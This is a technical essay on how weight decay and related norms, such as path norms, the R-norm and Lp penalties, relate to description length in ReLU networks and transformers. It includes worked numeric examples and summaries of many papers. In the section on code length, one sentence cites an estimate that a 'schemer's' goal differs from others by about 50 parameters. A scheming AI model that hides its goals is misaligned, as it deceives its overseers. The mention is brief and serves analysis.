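By Pythagoras, a perpendicular step always lengthens w. Without decay, the weights keep growing and the effective learning rate falls towards zero. With decay, the two effects can cancel. If the gradient has size G when w has length 1, each step adds η²G²/‖w‖² to the squared norm, and decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². These are equal when ‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ), and w then turns by √(2ηλ) radians per step. (Van Laarhoven's paper prints the effective rate at this point as √(η/λ), but its own formulas give √(ηλ).)

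Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) derive this balance for several optimizers in *Rotational Equilibrium*. For AdamW, a neuron with C weights settles at a norm of √(ηC/(2λ)). With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and C = 1,000, the norm is 2.24, and with the usual momentum setting of 0.9 the weights rotate by about 0.19 degrees per step. Doubling λ lowers the norm to 1.58 and increases the rotation to 0.26 degrees per step, so the smaller norm reflects a change in training speed rather than a simpler function.

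If this account is right, controlling the rotation directly should give the benefits of weight decay without shrinking the weights. Kosson and colleagues tested this by holding each neuron's norm fixed and setting its average rotation. An image classifier reached 92.2% accuracy with AdamW, 91.1% with decay switched off and 92.4% with controlled rotation. A small translation model at first scored 20.0 instead of 34.6 with controlled rotation, because its original decay had been too weak for the weights to reach equilibrium during training. After light tuning it scored 34.7.

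The equilibrium is an average over noisy updates, and the norm may not settle in every model. Amin (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, solves a small normalized regression model exactly and finds that its equilibrium is unstable under a constant learning rate and weight decay. In real training, the learning rate usually falls over time, which lowers the equilibrium norm. Apte extends a proposal by Defazio to scale weight decay down along with the learning rate. In the AdamW formula, this keeps η/λ constant, and therefore the equilibrium norm as well.

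This makes a network's total norm hard to interpret. In the experiments in *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), weight decay shrank two scale-invariant layers much more than the output layer, which was not scale-invariant. A drop in the total norm can therefore come mostly from layers whose norm does not affect the function.

### A transformer block, weight by weight

A transformer passes a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, through a series of blocks. In each block, attention computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value moves to the first. An output matrix maps the result back into the stream. A small two-layer network, the MLP, then takes the stream as input and adds its own result.

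Most current transformer designs normalize the residual stream just before attention and again before the MLP. This removes the scale of the earlier layers' combined output, but not the scale of the matrices applied to the normalized stream. Rescaling most matrices on their own therefore changes the function, though many can be scaled up without changing it if another matrix is scaled down to compensate. The table follows Kim's list and adds a row for query-key normalization, which normalizes the queries and keys.

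| Weights | Effect of multiplying them alone by c > 0 | Partner that can be divided by c |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Attention scores grow c-fold | Key |
| Query or key, with query-key normalization | None | None needed |
| Value | Attention output grows c-fold | Output matrix |
| First MLP layer, ReLU | MLP output grows c-fold | Second MLP layer |
| First MLP layer, GELU | Output changes unevenly | None |
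| SwiGLU value path | MLP output grows c-fold | Second MLP layer |
| SwiGLU gate | Output changes unevenly | None |

GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, turns 1 into 0.84 and 2 into 1.95. Doubling the input and halving the output therefore gives 0.98 instead of 0.84, so the two changes don't cancel. SwiGLU multiplies two linear projections of the stream, one of which (the gate) first passes through a smooth function. The matrix that turns the final stream into next-token scores isn't scale-invariant either, since doubling it doubles the margin between scores.

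Some weights are scale-invariant only as a group. If the token embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream shrink by the same factor, the stream shrinks by that factor too, and each normalization layer cancels the change. This assumes that a final normalization layer comes before the scores, and that the embeddings and the score matrix don't share weights. Together with the trades in the table, this group rescaling lets the value matrices, output matrices and both ReLU layers all shrink towards zero without changing the function. So even without query-key normalization, most of a transformer's weights can contribute nothing to its smallest norm.

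*ARO* (2026) explains that rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix that touches it leaves an RMS-normalized transformer's function unchanged. The rotation preserves the L2 norm but can change L0 and L1. For example, rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which raises L0 from 1 to 2 and L1 from 1 to about 1.41. The number of nonzero parameters can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of axes that doesn't affect the L2 norm.

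### The low-rank penalty in attention

Without query-key normalization, attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product. A matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions by factors called singular values. Its rank is the number of non-zero singular values, and its nuclear norm is their sum. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) shows that an L2 penalty on the query and key matrices acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product.

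The reason is the same as for the ReLU neuron. To give the product of two matrices a singular value s, one matrix can contribute a and the other s/a. Half the sum of the squares of these two numbers is smallest when both are √s, and it then equals s. Adding these minimums over all the singular values gives the nuclear norm of the product. For any two matrices, half the sum of their squared Frobenius norms is at least the nuclear norm of their product, with equality when they split every singular value s equally, as √s and √s.

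Factoring a weight matrix into two changes which solutions the penalty favours. Kobayashi and colleagues work out a linear case in which a penalty of strength λ subtracts λ from each singular value and stops at zero, as the lasso does with coefficients. If the unpenalized solution has singular values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, then λ = 0.5 leaves 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the rank falls from five to three. With a single matrix instead of two factors, the same penalty acts like ridge regression, dividing every singular value by 1.5 and leaving the rank at five.

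Low rank shortens the description, because a d-by-d matrix of rank r takes only about 2dr numbers to specify. But a matrix with a lower nuclear norm can have a higher rank. A matrix with ten nonzero singular values of 0.1 has nuclear norm 1 and rank 10, while a matrix with a single nonzero singular value of 2 has nuclear norm 2 and rank 1.

Kobayashi and colleagues prove that, with infinitesimal steps and bounded factors, the gap between the two penalties shrinks to zero exponentially during training. For AdamW, they have only a simplified argument and experiments in which more weight decay lowered the rank. In Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, the two sides of the inequality are nearly equal. This shows that the factors are nearly balanced, but not that their product has low rank, since the factors of a full-rank product can also be balanced. Han and colleagues later trained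 a billion-parameter model and found that the default λ = 0.1 left its attention products close to full rank. Raising λ to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but barely changed that of the value-output product. The low-rank effect may therefore be small at the usual strength of weight decay.

With query-key normalization, L2 decay shrinks the query and key matrices without changing the function, because their length doesn't matter. Li (2026), in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, replaces L2 decay with a decay that subtracts an equal amount from every singular value. Subtracting 1 from singular values of 4 and 2 raises their ratio from 2 to 3, which changes the function, whereas scaling both by 0.9 leaves the ratio at 2. In a test on addition modulo 97, with 40% of the sums used for training, Li's decay reached 95% test accuracy within 3,000 steps,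 while L2 decay was still below 50%. These results are preliminary, without repeated runs, and Li does not claim that the lower rank caused the generalization. The advantage of Li's decay comes from the path the weights take during training, since the nuclear norm is no better than the L2 norm for ranking these networks. Shrinking a scale-invariant matrix lowers both norms without changing the function.

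### Measures that rescaling cannot change

The most direct repair is to minimize the norm over all rescalings, as in the balancing calculation. Another is the path norm, which Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) use in *Path-SGD* to build an optimizer that rescaling does not affect. Each path from an input to an output has a product of the weights along it, and the L1 or L2 path norm is the L1 or L2 norm of the list of these products. Rescaling a neuron multiplies one weight on each path through it by c and divides another by c, so the products stay the same. The neurons with weights (10, 0.1) and (2, 2) have path norms of 1 and 4. A large network has too many paths to list, but Neyshabur and colleagues compute the path norm in a single forward pass.

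Two measures that are unaffected by rescaling can still rank networks differently. Suppose one network has two single-input neurons, with weight products 3 and 4, and another has one neuron with weight product 6. The single neuron has the lower balanced squared L2 norm (12 versus 14) and the lower L1 path norm (6 versus 7), but the pair has the lower L2 path norm (5 versus 6). Splitting a neuron into 100 weaker copies with the same total output cuts its L2 path norm to a tenth but leaves the other two measures unchanged.

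The normalized margin, q/‖θ‖ᴰ, corrects only for the overall scale of the weights. With one input of 1 and a margin equal to the output, a neuron with weights (10, 0.1) has a normalized margin of about 0.01, while the balanced version with weights (1, 1) computes the same function and has a normalized margin of 0.5. Maximizing the normalized margin over the weights selects the balanced version. In a network with normalization layers, however, shrinking the scale-invariant weights always raises the normalized margin without changing any answer, so maximizing doesn't remove the dependence on their scale.

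| Measure | What it removes | What remains arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| Norm minimized over rescalings | Scale traded between a neuron's two sides | L1 or L2; scale-invariant weights, which cost nothing |
| Path norm | Scale traded between a neuron's two sides | L1 or L2; neurons that cancel each other |
| Normalized margin | Overall scale | Scale traded between sides, unless maximized; scale-invariant weights |

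None of these measures depends only on the function. For example, adding the cancelling pair of neurons from the first section raises the L1 path norm from 1 to 7 without changing the function. The path norm also has practical limits. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) reports that standard pretrained image classifiers have very large L1 path norms, while sparse versions that still perform well have much smaller ones. It also cites earlier experiments in which the path norm tracked generalization poorly as networks got deeper.

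### Code length depends on a code

The objection that description length is also arbitrary, because it depends on the code, is fair for the code length of the weights. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with one ReLU neuron. It measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a distribution around the trained weights from a fixed bell curve around zero. This divergence can be read as the number of bits needed to send the weights, to limited precision, to someone who knows the bell curve. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1 and each weight's standard deviation equals its size, the neuron (1, 1) takes about 1.4 bits and its rescaled version (10, 0.1) takes about 143. Rescaling further increases the number of bits without limit. Minimizing over rescalings removes this excess, and in the paper's image-classification experiments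 it typically cut the divergence to about a quarter.

By contrast, changing the programming language changes the length of a function's shortest program by at most a constant. If that constant is 10,000 bits for two languages, switching between them can't reverse a ranking in which the lengths differ by more than 20,000 bits. Rescaling can make the norm of a single function as large as we like. In a plain ReLU network, we can remove this freedom by taking the smallest norm over all rescalings, but no similar step picks out a correct programming language, so the choice of language can decide the ranking when the lengths are close. Carlsmith's estimate separates a schemer's goal from others by 50 parameters, which would be well within a constant of 10,000 bits.

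## Why weight decay in a ReLU network penalizes neurons by L1

In a linear model, an L2 penalty spreads weight over every useful feature. In a ReLU network, it still spreads weight over each neuron's inputs, but splitting a neuron into copies that together compute the same function does not lower the minimum penalty.

The reason is that balancing a neuron brings its squared norm down to 2AB, where A is the L2 norm of its input weights and B is the size of its output weight. Call the product AB the neuron's strength. For a network with one hidden layer and no penalty on the biases, the smallest squared L2 norm over all rescalings is therefore

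2 × (A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + A₃B₃ + …).

Strengths are never negative, so the sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the list of strengths. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) state this in terms of output weights in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* If every neuron is rescaled so that its input weights have norm 1, its strength is the absolute value of its output weight. Minimizing the squared L2 norm of the whole network is therefore the same as minimizing the L1 norm of these output weights.

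We can compare two ways of using more weights to compute the same function as a neuron that reads one feature and has input and output weights of 1.

| Network | L0 | Total strength | Squared L2 when balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron reading one feature | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| One neuron reading four identical copies of the feature | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Four identical neurons reading one feature | 8 | 1 | 2 |

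Copying the feature halves the penalty because A is an L2 norm, but copying the neuron doesn't reduce it because the strengths add up. If the network has several outputs, B is the L2 norm of the neuron's output weights, so weight spreads across the outputs too. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) calls the L1 penalty on neurons the secret sparsity of weight decay and compares it to the lasso.

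Replacing two neurons with one can also strictly reduce the weight decay penalty. Suppose two neurons have output weights of 1 and input weights (3, 0) and (0, 4), and both are active on exactly the same training examples. A single neuron with output weight 1, input weights (3, 4) and the sum of their biases gives the same output as the pair on every training example. The total strength falls from 3 + 4 = 7 to 5. The merged neuron has more nonzero input weights than either original, but the network has fewer weights overall. On new inputs that activate only one of the two original neurons, the merged network can give a different output.

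### The total change of slope

With a single input x, the graph of each ReLU neuron is two straight pieces that meet at a kink, where the slope changes by an amount equal in size to the neuron's strength. If no two neurons share a kink, the total strength is the sum of the absolute slope changes in the network's graph.

Savarese and colleagues prove that the smallest total strength for a function f is

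max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The integral is the total change of slope, which for a piecewise linear function is the sum of the sizes of the slope changes at its kinks. The other term matters when a function is steep but hardly bends. The line f(x) = x has no kinks, but a network without a linear term must represent it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), whose total strength is 2.

*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to any number of inputs and removes the correction by giving the network an unpenalized linear term. The resulting quantity is now usually called the R-norm. *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias* (Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford, 2023) uses a compact definition, in which the R-norm of a function is the smallest total strength with which a one-hidden-layer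 ReLU network, plus an unpenalized affine term v·x + c, can represent it. The network can have any width, including infinite width, so a smooth curve can have a finite R-norm although no finite network computes it exactly. For a function of one input, the R-norm is the total change of slope.

The R-norm depends only on the function, so rescaling a neuron or adding a cancelling pair leaves it unchanged. It is still a poor guide to description length. With two or more inputs, a single neuron's crease runs on forever in a straight line or plane, and functions whose creases stop can be very expensive. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, give the example of the pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|), which no one-hidden-layer network of finite norm can represent, whatever its width. With two hidden layers, nine weights of ±1 and one bias are enough. (Parity, whose R-norm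 grows with the number of bits, gets its own section.)

### Five points that weight decay cannot decide between

Suppose the training inputs are x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and the targets are y = 0, 0, 1, 3, 6. The slopes between neighboring points are 0, 1, 2 and 3.

Connecting the points with straight lines takes three neurons, ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3). The slope rises by 1 at each kink, so the total change in slope is 3.

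Two neurons are also enough. A line of slope 1.5 through (2, 1) connects the flat line through the first two points to the line of slope 3 through the last two. The kinks are at 4/3 and 8/3, and the function is 1.5 ReLU(x − 4/3) + 1.5 ReLU(x − 8/3). At x = 3, it gives 2.5 + 0.5 = 3. The total change in slope is again 3. One neuron is too few, even with a free affine term, because one of its two straight pieces would have to pass through at least three of the five points, and no three of them lie on a line.

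The number of neurons has no upper limit. We can replace the kink at 4/3 with 100 kinks of 0.015 each, placed symmetrically around it between x = 1 and x = 5/3. To the right of all of them, the small ReLUs add up to the same line as before, so the values at the training points don't change. Doing the same at 8/3 gives a network with 200 neurons and a total change of 3. With more and more kinks, the graph approaches a smooth convex curve, and the total change stays at 3.

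No fit has an R-norm below 3, because the average slope is 0 between the first two points and 3 between the last two, so the slope must rise by at least 3. All of these fits therefore minimize the R-norm, and each has a balanced squared L2 norm of 6. Weight decay without a penalty on biases cannot distinguish between them, while minimizing L0 selects a network with two neurons.

The shortest rule for these data is probably x(x − 1)/2, the formula for the triangular numbers. Its slope, x − ½, rises by 4 between x = 0 and x = 4 alone, so weight decay penalizes the formula more than any fit described so far. No finite ReLU network can compute it exactly.

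Ties like this also occur in trained networks. Savarese and colleagues fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 neurons, using a very small L2 penalty. The two networks learned different functions, but both reached the minimum cost of 4.35, the same as connecting neighboring points with straight lines.

### Penalties below L1

In *Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2025) break the tie by raising each strength to a power p between 0 and 1 and adding the results, a sum they call the Lp path norm. At p = 1, the sum is the total change of slope. As p approaches 0, each non-zero term approaches 1, so the sum approaches the number of neurons. The table uses p = 0.5, which replaces each strength with its square root.

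| Fit to the five points | Neurons | Slope changes | Total (p = 1) | Total of square roots (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the dots | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | **3** | 3 |
| Middle line of slope 1.5 | **2** | 1.5, 1.5 | **3** | 2.45 |
| Middle line of slope 1 | **2** | 1, 2 | **3** | **2.41** |
| Nearly smooth curve | 200 | 200 of 0.015 | **3** | 24.5 |
| Kinks at 1.5 and 3.9 | **2** | 2, 10 | 12 | 4.58 |

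The network in the last row, 2 ReLU(x − 1.5) + 10 ReLU(x − 3.9), shows why L0 shouldn't be used on its own. It also fits all five points with two neurons. If the second kink moves to 3.99, the slope has to change by 100 there to reach the last point, and the required change grows without limit as the kink approaches 4. L0 counts neurons and ignores their size, so it can't rule out any of these networks.

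For networks with a single input variable, Nakhleh and Nowak prove that minimizing the Lp penalty with a small enough p gives a fit that is minimal under both L0 and L1.

1. For any p below 1, every best fit also has the smallest possible total change of slope, which rules out huge weights. The best fits can differ only where several points in a row bend the same way, and there only in the slopes of a few connecting lines.
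2. As a function of those slopes, the cost is strictly concave, so its minimum is at an extreme setting. In the five-point example, the connecting line can have any slope from 1 to 2, and the minimum is at 1 or 2. This leaves finitely many candidates, at least one of which has the fewest neurons possible.
3. As p approaches 0, the cost of each candidate approaches its number of neurons. Below some threshold p*, the cheapest candidate is therefore one with the fewest neurons.

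The slope-1.5 fit is thus never optimal, although it has only two neurons. Lines of slope 1 and 2 tie because both have slope changes of 1 and 2, in opposite orders. For all but finitely many values of p, the solution is unique apart from such symmetries.

How small p has to be depends on the data. In the five-point example any p below 1 works, because 1 + 2ᵖ is then less than 3. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that any p below 1 also works whenever no more than two points in a row bend the same way. In general, though, a p below 1 can still favor a longer list of slope changes. For example, the lists 1.5, 1.5 and 2.8, 0.1, 0.1 both add up to 3. The longer list has the smaller penalty at p = 0.5 (2.31 against 2.45), but the shorter one does at p = 0.1 (2.08 against 2.70). The proof shows that p* exists but gives no efficient way to compute it.

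With several inputs, the Lp path norm multiplies each input weight and bias by the neuron's output weight, then applies the power p to each product separately. When p is small enough, minimizing this norm also minimizes the number of non-zero input weights and biases in the active neurons, so it stops the spreading within neurons too. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that a threshold p* exists in this case as well, but they do not prove that the solution still minimizes L1.

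They trained networks with 80 hidden neurons on six points that rise to a plateau and fall again. The sparsest fit has three neurons. Their algorithm repeatedly applies an L1 penalty that is stronger for weights that were small at the previous step. At p = 0.4, a strength of 0.01 is pushed towards zero about 16 times as hard as a strength of 1. After 100,000 passes over the data, only the run with p = 0.4 had reached the three-neuron fit. The runs with p = 0.7 and p = 1 had one small extra neuron, and the network trained with AdamW was far less sparse.

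By the theorem, the three-neuron fit is the only minimizer for these data at both p = 0.4 and p = 0.7. The optimizer therefore failed to reach the minimizer in the p = 0.7 run, which could happen at any p because the penalty is not convex. In another test, with 10 random points in 50 dimensions, all three values of p gave far sparser networks than AdamW, and p = 0.4 gave the sparsest.

### What changes when biases are penalized

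So far the L2 penalty has excluded the biases. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, show that including them breaks the tie in a different way. The bias then counts as an input weight, so a neuron with input weight w and bias b has input norm √(w² + b²). Its kink is at x = −b/w, so this norm equals |w|√(1 + x²). The penalty on each slope change is therefore its size times √(1 + x²), which is larger for kinks farther from zero.

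This factor is strictly convex in x, so merging two kinks of the same sign at their weighted average position always lowers the penalty. Two such merges turn the three-neuron fit to the five points into the two-neuron fit. Half of the middle kink, at x = 2, merges with the kink at 1 to give a kink of size 1.5 at 4/3, and the other half merges with the kink at 3 to give a kink of size 1.5 at 8/3. The total change of slope stays at 3, but the penalty falls from 6.81 to 6.77.

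The difference in penalty is less than 1% here, and it depends on where zero is. For these inputs, the connecting line with the lowest penalty has a slope of 1.9. If we subtract 2 from every input so that they run from −2 to 2, that slope becomes 1.5, and the penalty for joining the dots is 6% higher than for the lowest-penalty fit (3.83 against 3.61). The choice of origin has nothing to do with the pattern in the data, but it changes which function has the lowest penalty.

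Boursier and Flammarion prove that, with a free affine term, the lowest-norm fit is always unique. It also has the fewest possible kinks, unless six or more points in a row follow a convex or concave curve, in which case it may have more. They construct an example where it does. For classification with one input, the maximum-margin function has the fewest possible kinks without any such condition.

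In an experiment with networks of 200 neurons trained on a small one-input dataset, penalizing the biases gave a learned function with two kinks, the fewest possible. Without the penalty on biases, the kinks were scattered and part of the graph was almost smooth. When training started from small weights, the learned functions were sparse with or without this penalty.

A network can use more than two neurons to represent a function with two kinks. Identical neurons can share a kink without increasing the L1 penalty, which is the same however the weight is split between them. Boursier and Flammarion note that many neurons may stay non-zero while lining up in a few directions. Merging them afterwards would shorten the description, but weight decay does not favor merging during training.

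### Depth and the exponent 2/L

In deeper networks, weight decay can act as an Lp penalty with p < 1. In a diagonal linear network, each effective weight w is the product of L factors, and the smallest possible sum of their squares is L|w|^(2/L), so p = 2/L. Apart from the factor L, the penalty at depth 4 is the sum of the square roots of the weights' absolute values, and as L grows it approaches a count of the non-zero weights.

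| Depth L | Exponent 2/L | Cost of a weight of 0.01, relative to a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, apply this to ordinary networks by replacing every weight with a product of L factors. They prove that weight decay on the factors has the same local and global minima as an L(2/L) penalty on the original weights. Finding a good minimum is still difficult. A product of many small random numbers is usually close to zero, so standard initial weights fail. With more than two factors, a weight at zero also stays there, because the penalty rises more steeply than the loss can fall. In one experiment with four factors, a network trained at a low learning rate generalized as well as one with 99.4% of its weights removed, but it was not sparse.

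In a deep linear network with full weight matrices, the same exponent applies to the singular values of the product of the matrices, as *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) recalls from earlier work. Adding a factor can therefore change which of two matrices has the lower weight decay penalty. In the earlier example, one matrix has ten singular values of 0.1 and the other has a single one of 2. With two factors, the rank-ten matrix has the lower penalty. With three, the sums of the singular values to the power 2/3 are 2.15 and 1.59, so the rank-one matrix does.

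Weight decay on a deep ReLU network does not always add up neuron strengths raised to the power 2/L. *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks* (2022) studies networks with a single ReLU layer and extra linear layers. When these networks have one input, the penalty on a function is its one-hidden-layer penalty raised to the power 2/L, so the exponent applies to the whole sum rather than to each neuron. Every fit to the five points with a total change of 3 therefore has a penalty of 3^(2/L), and these fits stay tied at any depth.

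Ongie and Parhi prove that part of the pattern holds for general ReLU networks with L layers of weights. Multiplying a function by 8 in a three-layer network requires only doubling each layer (with matching changes to the biases), so the squared norm rises by a factor of 4, which is 8^(2/3). They also prove that with three or more layers, and at least two inputs and two outputs, the average of two functions can require a larger norm than either function. This can't happen with the R-norm, but it is typical of Lp penalties with p < 1. For N training examples, some minimum-norm solution has at most N² neurons in each hidden layer, but there is no general theorem that the minimum-norm solution has the fewest neurons or weights. There is also no explicit formula for the minimum norm in terms of the function, as there is for one hidden layer.

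A network can compress its input to k numbers, carry them through many layers that each copy them with k weights of 1, and then compute its answer. In a very deep network, most layers only copy, so the average squared norm per layer approaches k or less. Ongie and Parhi report a conjecture by Jacot that, for piecewise linear functions, the limit is exactly the smallest k that works. For any non-constant piecewise linear function of one input, the limit is 1, however many kinks the function has. This suggests that the limit depends on how many numbers the network has to carry, regardless of how complicated the computation at either end is.

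At finite depth, weight decay can also give a small penalty to a function that has a short description but a very large R-norm. The function 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it ten times gives a sawtooth with 1,024 straight pieces of slope ±1,024. A network with one hidden layer needs 1,023 neurons to represent this sawtooth, each with a strength of 2,048, so its squared L2 norm is at least 4.2 million. A network with ten hidden layers of two neurons each needs 40 weights, and their squares add up to 382.

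The reduction comes from letting each layer amplify the one before it. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) study a deep version of the L1 path norm that penalizes this amplification. They prove that, for functions of one input, a function's norm at any depth stays within a constant factor of its norm with one hidden layer. The sawtooth therefore has a large norm however many layers the network has, even though 40 weights are still enough to describe it.

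## How a wide network memorizes examples at low norm

Unlike the sawtooth, which has a short description and a large norm, a network that memorizes data can have a long description and a very small norm if the inputs have many dimensions. A linear model is enough to show this.

### Copying one entry or storing a hundred examples

Suppose we have n inputs, each a list of d entries that are +1 or −1. The inputs are mutually orthogonal, which means that multiplying any two of them entry by entry and adding the products gives 0. Each input's label is its first entry. One rule that fits the labels exactly is "copy entry one", which puts a weight of 1 on the first entry and 0 on the rest, so its squared L2 norm is 1. Describing this rule only requires naming one of d entries, which takes log₂ d bits, or about 13 for d = 10,000.

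The exact fit with the lowest L2 norm is the sum of label times input, divided by d:

w = (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ)/d.

1. It fits every example. When we multiply w by the input xⱼ, orthogonality removes every term except yⱼ(xⱼ·xⱼ)/d, and xⱼ·xⱼ = d, so the output is yⱼ.
2. Its squared norm is n/d. The cross terms vanish again, and each of the n remaining terms is d/d² = 1/d.
3. No exact fit has a smaller norm. Any other exact fit is w + v, where v gives 0 on every training input. Since w is a combination of those inputs, v is orthogonal to w, and the squared norm is n/d plus the squared norm of v.

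With n = 100 and d = 10,000, the squared norm is 0.01, a hundredth of the rule's.

On a new input, this solution adds up the training labels, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. This is close to a lookup table, though it still slightly reflects the rule. The weight on the first entry is n/d = 0.01, because each label times its own first entry is 1. The other 9,999 weights have a combined squared norm of 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099, so on a random input they add noise with a standard deviation of √0.0099 ≈ 0.0995. The signal of 0.01 is about a tenth of that, so the output has the right sign about 54% of the time.

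In general the signal is √(n/(d − n)) standard deviations, which gives the following figures for d = 10,000.

| Examples n | Lowest squared norm, n/d | Accuracy on new random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 84% |
| 9,000 | 0.9 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100% |

The gap closes at n = d because only one setting of the weights fits all d orthogonal inputs, and that setting is the rule.

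L0 and L1 favor the rule from the start. The output on these inputs can't exceed the L1 norm of the weights, so every exact fit has an L1 norm of at least 1, and the rule's is exactly 1. If the other entries look random, the lowest-L2 solution for 100 examples has an L1 norm of about 8 and about 9,200 non-zero weights.

The lowest squared norm, n/d, doesn't depend on the labels. It would still be 0.01 if we replaced them with coin flips, so a low L2 norm here is no evidence that the labels follow a rule. The inputs don't have to be exactly orthogonal for the norm to be low. For random inputs, *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020) bounds the squared norm of the lowest-norm linear fit. Rescaled to inputs of this length, the bound is 2n/d, as long as n is at most a certain fraction of d.

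### One neuron per example, or one per group

With many more than d examples, a linear function can no longer fit arbitrary labels, and the network has to use its ReLUs. The simplest way is to give each example its own neuron. For the example xᵢ, take

2 ReLU(xᵢ·x/d − ½).

On xᵢ, xᵢ·xᵢ/d is 1, so the neuron outputs 1. On another random input x, x·xᵢ/d is typically around 1/√d. For d = 10,000 this is 0.01, far below ½, so the neuron outputs 0. The sum of n such neurons, one per example and each with the sign of its example's label, fits all the data. Each neuron's input weights are all ±1/d, so their L2 norm is 1/√d and the neuron's strength is 2/√d. The total strength is 2n/√d, or 2,000 for n = 100,000 and d = 10,000.

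Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj then let several examples share a neuron. Each neuron responds only to inputs in one cap, a region of the sphere. Later work calls this the cap construction.

1. Sort the examples into groups of m that share a label. For a group labeled +1, take the lowest-norm w that gives w·x = 1 on every member. As in the linear case, its norm is about √(m/d).
2. Use the neuron ReLU(2w·x − 1), which outputs 1 on every member. For a group labeled −1, flip the sign of the output weight.
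3. On an example outside the group, w·x is a random number with a typical size of √(m/d). The neuron outputs 0 as long as this number stays below ½. The largest such value over all the outside examples is a few times √(ln d) larger than the typical one, so m can be as large as a small constant times d/ln d.
4. Each neuron has a strength of about 2√(m/d), and there are n/m of them, so the total is about 2n/√(md).

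Sharing therefore divides the total strength by √m. At the largest allowed m, the total is of order n√(ln d)/d. With d = 10,000 and n = 100,000 examples, groups of 50 are safe because the typical size of w·x is 0.071, a seventh of the threshold. The chance that w·x crosses the threshold for any of the 200 million neuron–example pairs is below 1%. The network then has 2,000 neurons and a total strength of about 283.

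Ardeshir and colleagues prove a version for random sign inputs, when n is between d and a small constant times d². (Below d, a linear function fits the data, and its R-norm is 0.) They state the bound as 4n√(ln d)/d, but the 4 doesn't follow from their proof. The proof uses groups of at least d/(256 ln d) examples, and its last line drops the resulting factor of √256 = 16, so the constant should be 64. The proof also allows groups twice that size, and keeping the examples outside these larger groups below the threshold raises the constant to about 90. The growth rate is unaffected. But for the example above, a constant of 64 gives a bound of about 1,900, hardly better than using one neuron per example. The groups of 50 do better because the proof uses very conservative group sizes, only four to eight examples each in this case.

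### Fewer neurons can mean a far larger norm

When n is much larger than d, a network can memorize with less total strength than the cap construction uses. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) shows that random labels require a total strength of order √n for inputs of length 1, which becomes √(n/d) for sign inputs. It also constructs a network that comes within logarithmic factors of this, if a small average error is acceptable. So the total strength needed to memorize still grows as it did in the linear model, where the norm was √(n/d).

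The same paper describes a network with 4n/d neurons, close to the fewest possible. The construction takes d examples at a time, finds the flat surface that passes through them, and uses four neurons to build a function that is zero outside a thin slab around that surface. The slab must be thin enough to exclude every other example, which requires huge weights. The total strength is at least of order n²/√d for inputs of length 1, and n²/d for sign inputs.

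| Exact fit to 100,000 random labels, d = 10,000 | Neurons | Weights | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin slabs | **40** | **400,000** | about 1,000,000 or more |
| Caps, 50 examples each | 2,000 | 20 million | **283** |
| One neuron per example | 100,000 | 1 billion | 2,000 |

Going from slabs to caps multiplies the parameter count by 50 and divides the strength by several thousand. Adding neurons doesn't in itself raise the norm, because the total strength is the sum of what the neurons contribute, however many there are. The parameter count rises by about 10,000 weights with each new neuron, even a weak one. Extra width doesn't in itself lower the norm either, as the last row shows, and Ardeshir and colleagues note that some lowest-R-norm fit always has at most n − d − 1 neurons. For these data that limit is still 89,999 neurons, or about 900 million weights, to reproduce 100,000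 bits of labels.

The two measures conflict most for exact fits. The near-optimal network of Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues is also narrow. To fit n examples in d dimensions with error ε, it needs n/(dε) neurons, up to logarithmic factors. Deep networks can use far fewer parameters. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) shows that they can memorize n points with about √n weights, but each weight must then store about √n bits.

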